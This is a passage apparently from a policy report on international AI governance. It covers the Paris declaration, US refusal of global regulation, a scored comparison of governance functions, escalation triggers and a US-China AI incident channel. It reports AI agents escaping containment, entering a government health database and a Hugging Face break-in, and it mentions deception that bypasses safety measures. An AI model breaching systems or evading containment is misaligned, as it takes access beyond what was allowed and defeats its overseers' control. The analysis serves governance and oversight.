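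The declaration again sets no limits on development. Companies must be able to stop a model, but they have not agreed on when they would have to. Stanciuc reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, said the declaration lacked teeth. People who fear loss of control had asked for much more. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026), speaking for the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, had called for licences, criminal liability for executives and a halt to AI systems that improve themselves.

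The declaration also asks for less at the international level than the September Call did. It relies on national authorities and existing networks, and its signatories agreed only to explore whether a cooperation mechanism on incidents would help. The change may reflect who signed. Companies and three more countries with significant AI developers (Britain, France and Japan) signed in Paris, while only five of the 20 countries behind the Call had signed by 10 November. It may have been easier to request a new international institution in a text that the companies and most of their home governments did not have to sign.

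### The American response

President Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September that the United States "rejects" attempts to regulate AI globally. According to ABC News, he said the country was well ahead of China and would stay ahead. The next day, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that worries about control did not justify a pause or a new global governance structure.

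The breach did not change this position. Kratsios had already rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI" in September 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*.

The administration did ask for some safety measures at home. On 29 September, Trump and several companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI, so the accord is not limited to systems that surpass people. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

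Outside audits under the accord serve much the same function as independent evaluation under the Paris declaration. The main difference is that the American companies answer to their own government. Google and Meta joined the accord but not the declaration, while OpenAI and Anthropic joined both.

The United States was also willing to cooperate on one international function, incident reporting. The Center on International Cooperation describes a narrow deal on AI incidents between the United States and China, neither of which had signed the Call or the Paris declaration. The deal fits Bucknall and colleagues' argument that rivals can share rules for reporting incidents at little risk. It is also some of the best evidence that a loss-of-control event raises demand for incident reporting, because neither government wanted to join a wider campaign.

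### Interests and sovereignty

Countries that fear an accident equally can still disagree about an international inspectorate, because its burdens fall unevenly. Suppose an inspectorate would give every country extra safety worth 5. If the burden on most countries were 1, they would have a net gain of 4. A country with leading developers would bear a burden of 12 from delays and exposed secrets, for a net loss of 7. If its own audits could provide safety worth 4 with a burden of 2, it would gain 2 and prefer those. It would accept the inspectorate only if it valued the added safety far more than the others did.

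This reasoning fits the American position well and helps explain why most of the countries behind the Call could support a new institution so easily. It also fits Russia's statement, which accepted the need for human control but left the means to each state. Sovereignty seems to affect who performs a function more than which functions governments want. Zeng and colleagues' position on chip controls follows the same pattern.

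But interests may not fully explain the American refusal, because beliefs about the threat differed too. ABC News reports that Trump was still calling fears about AI a "hoax" that September. A government that does not believe in a danger has no reason to want an institution to guard against it, as the theory that functions follow threats would predict. The accord suggests that the administration took some risks seriously, but a president may approve audits to reassure voters and investors. American statements and actions do not show how much of the refusal came from disbelief and how much from a wish to stay ahead.

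Although Britain hosts Google DeepMind, one of the leading developers, it signed the Paris declaration after refusing to sign the Paris statement of February 2025. The breach may have changed its position. But the declaration also addressed the security risks that Britain had found missing from the statement, so Britain might have signed the same text in 2025.

### Why the comparison is weak evidence

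Some of the new demand for evaluation would probably have come without any breach, because a great deal else changed in these months. In the week before the Security Council meeting, OpenAI and Anthropic had called for a slower pace of development. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. Attention to AI had also been growing for years. The Center on International Cooperation notes that 128 of 194 speeches in the General Assembly's 2026 debate mentioned AI, up from five in 2022.

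Governments and companies had worked on evaluation for years, and the Paris declaration says it builds on earlier efforts, including the safety commitments companies made at the Seoul summit in 2024. A familiar function in a new text is therefore weak evidence that the breach shaped governments' priorities. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose governments had an 80 per cent chance of asking for incident reporting if the breach had shaped their priorities, and a 60 per cent chance if it had not. Someone who thought the two cases equally likely should then move only from 50 to 57 per cent confidence that it had. Unusual details deserve more weight than general headings. If the promise about shutdown during training had a 30 per cent chance of appearing in the first case and 5 per cent in the second, it would by itself move the same person from 50 to 86 per cent.

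The texts were also negotiated, so they record what all the signatories could accept. In the version on the Canadian prime minister's website, the passage on shared priorities calls for quick results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version add verification to that list. That one word could change how a reader classifies the declaration. The difference may reflect a late compromise or just an old draft. The absence of limits is also hard to interpret, because some leaders may have wanted them and given way to keep the others' support.

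Language about access raises the opposite problem, because negotiators may have added it to win signatures. The Call says that stronger oversight must not widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits. Its signatories include Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan, which had signed the founding agreement of China's WAICO in July. The Call also asks for access to expertise and trusted evaluation, which a country has a good safety reason to want if an escaped agent might enter its databases. That threat is a less obvious reason to share AI's benefits. The wording alone does not show which motive came first.

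### The panel's funding ties

Governments relied partly on the UN panel to understand the threat, so its independence matters. On 25 September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, an article for the British news outlet Byline Times, that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, whose systems the panel had assessed. According to Ahmed, the UN acknowledged conflicts of interest in response.

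The ties alone do not show that the panel reached a wrong conclusion, or which way they might have swayed it. A donor with money in OpenAI would presumably have preferred a gentler account of the breach than the panel's September brief. But donors can also influence a panel's agenda by supporting researchers who already see catastrophe as the main danger. Tucker and colleagues, who object to the panel's emphasis on misalignment, could see the ties as one reason for that emphasis.

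Some of the panel's evidence, such as METR's investigation, does not depend on the members' impartiality. The panel's judgement about what the breach means is harder to check, so governments have to take more of it on trust. The panel could publish its members' interests and keep people with ties to a company's funders away from briefs about that company. Strict rules could exclude many of the people who understand frontier models best, because they have at some point worked for the companies that build them or taken money from the same funders.

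## Choosing functions when the main threat is uncertain

The UN panel did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, so a government that relies on its advice still has to decide how much weight to give that danger. Waiting for better evidence is risky, because international bodies take years to set up. A government could instead look for functions that would be useful whichever threat turned out to be greatest.

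### Scoring the functions

One way to try this is to score the table by Ho and colleagues, which compares eight functions against four objectives, by counting a "yes" as 1, a "maybe" as 0.5 and a "no" as 0. A decision-maker who is fairly sure which objective matters most could give it a weight of 0.7 and the other three 0.1 each. A function's score is the sum of its four entries, each multiplied by the weight of its objective. If safe development comes first, for example, consensus-building scores 0.7 for its "yes" on safe development and 0.1 for its "yes" on spreading benefits, for a total of 0.8.

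| Function | Spreading benefits first | Harmonised regulation first | Safe development first | Geopolitical risk first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Consensus-building | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Developing frontier AI | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Access | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Standards | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Implementation support | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
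| Monitoring | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Control of inputs | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.75 |

No function reaches 0.5 in every column. Access reaches 0.5 in three, but whether that makes it the safest choice depends on the value assigned to a "maybe", because two of those scores are exactly 0.5. If a "maybe" counts as 0.4, both fall to 0.42 and access reaches 0.5 in only one column. If it counts as 0.6, developing frontier AI also reaches 0.5 in three columns. The weights matter less, since access scores 0.5 in those two columns whether the leading objective has a weight of 0.4 or 0.9, as long as the other three objectives share the rest equally.

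A combination of functions is more reliable than any single one. Among standards, consensus-building and monitoring, at least one function scores 0.75 or more in every column, or 0.7 or more if a "maybe" counts for nothing. This is a reason to divide effort among a few functions that suit different objectives, although the scores don't account for each function's cost or whether states would accept it.

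Safety research never scores above 0.35, yet many people who fear misalignment would put it first. Ho and colleagues gave it a "maybe" because they were unsure whether an international effort would speed up the research or spread its results. They gave control of inputs a "maybe" because states might need such controls if many actors become able to build seriously harmful systems. Treating that condition as half true hides how much the score depends on it. With safe development first, control of inputs scores 0.1 if the condition is false and 0.8 if it is true. A government would therefore gain more from finding out how close the world is to that condition than from adjusting the weights.

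### Starting from the reasons to cooperate

*What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis, Clare and colleagues, 2024) starts from four reasons for states to cooperate rather than from a threat. One is cross-border externalities, where one country's decisions affect people elsewhere, as when a developer releases a model that criminals use abroad. Another is regulatory arbitrage, where companies move to avoid strict rules, as they might to one of Belfield's compute havens. A third is uneven governance capacity, where some governments lack the staff or equipment to oversee AI, which leaves gaps that affect others too.

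The fourth reason is interoperability, the need for national rules and technical systems to work together. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that incompatible standards can split markets and make safety measures less effective. For example, a hidden mark that identifies an image as AI-made is of little use in a country whose software cannot read it.

Dennis and colleagues applied these factors to nine policy areas. They found strong benefits from international governance in five: model evaluations, incident monitoring, oversight of compute providers, risk management protocols, and content provenance (recording where content came from). The benefits were lower or mixed in the other four: chip distribution, bias mitigation, data privacy, and data provenance. The Centre for Future Generations' *What should be internationalised in AI Governance?*, a summary by one of the organisations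 behind the study, suggests governing these four nationally or with less international involvement.

A function can be important without needing many countries, so the result for chips need not contradict Belfield, whose whole plan depends on them. If five governments can control the supply of advanced chips, a worldwide body may add little. Oversight of compute providers works better when more countries take part, because a customer refused in one country can rent from a provider in another. This may explain why the results for chips and compute providers differ. The result for bias fits the Dutch benefits scandal, where a better national regulator would have helped more than a foreign inspector.

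Starting from reasons to cooperate also brings in incident monitoring. The scoring exercise could not have ranked it first under any choice of weights, because it is not one of Ho and colleagues' eight functions.

The method still requires a judgment about threats. Whether testing has large cross-border effects depends on what an untested model might do, and someone who expects escaped agents or engineered pandemics will see much larger effects than someone who expects faulty office software. The four factors also leave out some drawbacks of cooperation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions limits on sovereignty, slow negotiations and fewer chances for countries to experiment with different rules. These drawbacks are a reason to leave a function to national governments when the benefits of cooperation are small.

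### Functions that work against each other

Functions that are useful individually can still make a poor programme together, because one may undo another. When geopolitical risk ranks first, for example, access scores 0.5 and control of inputs scores 0.75. But a fund that spreads powerful models could defeat the purpose of restricting chips.

Ho and colleagues recognise this conflict in their proposal for a Frontier AI Collaborative, whose protective systems could also be exceptionally easy to misuse. They suggest that the Collaborative may have to exclude states likely to use AI for non-peaceful purposes, or require members to accept common rules first. Either condition would reduce the danger but leave out some of the people the Collaborative is meant to help.

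Another compromise is to delay access to new models. In one scenario in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, the United States slows its AI development under Chinese verification, and China might receive the previous generation of American models as part of the deal. A similar delay could work for poorer countries. If open-weight models are eight months behind the best closed ones, an access programme that offers only models at least a year old gives attackers very little, since they can already download something better. Schools and clinics still benefit if the programme also provides computing power and technical help.

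Such a programme would do little for defenders who need the newest models to find software flaws before attackers do. A separate scheme could give hospitals, utilities and software companies supervised early access. The compromise therefore depends on keeping the two groups apart, which becomes harder as the number of defenders grows.

Transparency and secrecy conflict in a similar way. Safety researchers, inspectors and foreign governments all want information about frontier models, but a rival could use much of it to catch up. Ho and colleagues point out that researchers who study a model's internal workings may not need the latest and most sensitive model.

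Inspectors who report only whether a developer is within a limit protect its secrets, but a country with no one on the inspection team cannot tell whether their finding reflects a careful check or a diplomatic favour. One remedy would be to publish the inspection methods, let several countries choose the inspectors and keep only the measurements secret.

The conflict between shared research and slower progress is harder to settle by controlling access, because the same discovery can improve both safety and capability. The effect of sharing depends on which it advances more. Suppose a dangerous system is eight years away and a reliable way to control it is ten years away, leaving a two-year gap in which the world is unprepared. A shared laboratory shortens the safety work by two years. If its discoveries also bring the dangerous system forward by two years, the gap is still two years and everyone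 has less time to prepare. If they bring the system forward by only six months, the gap shrinks to six months.

Nobody can forecast these dates so precisely, but a laboratory could still ask reviewers to estimate both effects before it funds or publishes a project. Its funding arrangements might conflict with the purpose of that review. Ho and colleagues suggest that the AI Safety Project could publish its safety findings and license other commercially valuable inventions to member states, as CERN does, to encourage countries to join. Someone who wants to slow capabilities would object to giving members capability advances in return for joining.

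### Starting small and agreeing on triggers

Governments can avoid some of these conflicts by starting with functions that are needed for several threats and adding stronger powers later. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) argues that civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance began with narrow, practical measures. It identifies four dangers that recur in national policies: cyberattacks, help with biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and loss of control.

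Governments are also adopting similar remedies for these dangers, according to the article. California requires companies to report critical incidents, including stolen model weights and loss of control. New York requires reports within about 72 hours, and Chinese frameworks require rapid reporting of serious incidents. China, the European Union and the United States all support testing before release, although the American arrangement is voluntary. Incident reporting and testing each help with more than one threat. For example, the same tests can reveal that a model is good at hacking and that it deceives its users.

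However, narrow agreements do not always expand. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 without an inspection system. Negotiations to add one collapsed in 2001, and the convention still has none. Once a weak institution exists, governments can point to it as proof that they have acted.

Agreeing on triggers in advance could make an institution more likely to gain stronger powers when it needs them. A trigger specifies what evidence will lead to stronger powers, who will judge that evidence and what will happen next. The UN advisory body left all of this to later judgement, and the capability thresholds in the Call for Control would trigger only a meeting. Triggers are easier to agree on before anyone knows whose company will be the first to meet them.

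Other fields provide models for AI incident response. The 1986 nuclear convention requires a state to give notice when an accident releases radioactive material that could cross a border and affect another state's safety. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) cites this convention, along with the rules for investigating aviation accidents and European rules for payment companies. Under the payment rules, an incident counted as major if it met one criterion at a high level or three at a lower level. A similar rule for AI would cover both a single serious break-in and a smaller failure with several worrying features.

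Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, add that triggers work only if everyone knows what counts as an incident and who will have the necessary data at each stage. They want the definition to cover patterns of incidents as well as single ones. For instance, a trigger based on the number of attempted escapes is useless if only the developer can count them and has no duty to report them.

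Even a good trigger will produce false alarms. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that leading models have become too dangerous to develop under the present rules. If the trigger detects this danger 80 per cent of the time, and goes off by mistake 10 per cent of the time when the models are not that dangerous, there is an 8 per cent chance of a correct alarm and a 9 per cent chance of a false one, so slightly more than half of all alarms would be false. The first response should therefore be easy to reverse, such as a joint investigation or a short pause, with longer restrictions only if the investigation confirms the danger.

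States also have to prepare for stronger powers before they need them. If a trigger is met in year two but inspectors need five years to develop their equipment, governments will know about the danger for three years before they can verify limits on it. They should therefore delay using intrusive powers, but not the research that makes those powers possible. Early preparation does not fully address the MIRI researchers' fear that the first clear evidence of danger might be a system nobody can stop. The more likely a government thinks that is, the earlier and more sensitive its triggers should be. If it thinks that is likely enough, it has little reason to wait for a trigger at all.

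### Incident reporting between the United States and China

The American and Chinese governments have begun to build a channel that could test this approach. In September 2026, shortly before President Xi Jinping visited Washington, American officials proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). The two presidents then agreed to set up a channel for incidents and a regular dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House refers to "super intelligence" and Beijing to AI.

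Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the dialogue should also let the countries exchange methods for testing advanced models (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Neither government had agreed to limits. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

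People who disagree about AI risk can support this channel for different reasons. Those who fear misuse want early warning of new kinds of attack, those who fear misalignment want to know how other developers' systems fail, and those who fear racing want to prevent one country from mistaking an accident for an attack. A 2024 proposal in Lawfare, an American publication on national-security law, called for an AI hotline covering both civilian and military systems. It cited the Cuban missile crisis, when the Soviet embassy in Washington still depended on telegraph messengers. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line the following year.

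A communication line is useful only if both sides use it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from the American defence secretary. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* therefore recommends regular exchanges outside emergencies. The channel would be bilateral, voluntary and limited to technical information, with no enforceable commitments.

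In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose regular meetings with a narrow agenda, drawing on the two countries' talks about military safety at sea. Those talks have existed since 1998, which supports their claim that rivals can keep such a dialogue going. But China cancelled meetings in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in April 2024. A similar break in AI talks could last longer than a generation of models.

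A voluntary reporting channel will probably work better for some threats than for others. Suppose an American AI agent accidentally enters a Chinese power company's network. If there is a 5 per cent chance that China will mistake this for an attack, and the resulting conflict would do the United States 200 units of harm, staying silent carries an expected loss of 10 units. If a report would expose secrets worth only 4 units, the United States should report. Now suppose an agent escapes inside an American laboratory, where China cannot see it. China has almost no chance of misunderstanding the incident, so the American government has little selfish reason to reveal it. The channel would then miss many of the hidden near-accidents from which alignment researchers could learn most.

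Whether an incident is reported can depend on how reportable incidents are defined. The break-in at Hugging Face would count under a list that GCSP's article suggests, which includes harmful autonomous cyberattacks and deception that bypasses safety measures. Under a definition limited to threats to national security, American officials could reasonably have decided not to report it. A channel between Washington and Beijing also would not have warned Australia about the OpenAI model that entered its health statistics service in June 2026. OpenAI found no evidence that the model reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*.

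A bilateral channel could later expand to more functions and more countries. Scher and colleagues would begin with monitoring and information-sharing, then add secure lines between senior officials and advance notice of large training runs and releases. They suggest standard reporting formats so that other countries can join later. The sequence below illustrates how triggers might connect these steps.

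| Step | What the two governments do | Evidence for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Notify each other of agreed types of incident | An AI agent causes serious damage across a border, or three similar failures occur within a year |
| Investigation | Examine serious incidents together and compare tests | Testers in both countries find that leading models can regularly escape containment |
| Restraint | Give notice of large training runs and let inspectors verify temporary limits | Testers in both countries find that developers can contain such models reliably |

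The first trigger relies on events that outsiders can often see, while the later ones need tests that both governments trust. Requiring testers in both countries to agree would protect each government from a false alarm raised by the other, but it would also let either government block the next step. Testers from several other countries could settle a disagreement, though both governments would have to give them access to their models.

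The existing channel has no published triggers of this kind. EconoTimes reported on 17 November that the two governments had not said who would staff it, what counts as a serious incident or what should follow an alert. It also cited Christopher LaRoche's argument that, without shared criteria, one country could still misread a technical failure as an attack. Two days later, Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the countries should work together to guard against AI risks and keep AI under human control. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions an action plan for the wider relationship but gives no further details about the channel.

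Controlling inputs could also interfere with the channel. The day after the Shenzhen meeting, CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported analysts' warnings that new American curbs on AI chips could strain the improved relationship. Someone who fears proliferation may consider the curbs worth that risk. The two governments could reduce it by agreeing to continue incident warnings during trade disputes and by keeping technical staff in regular contact when their leaders are not speaking.
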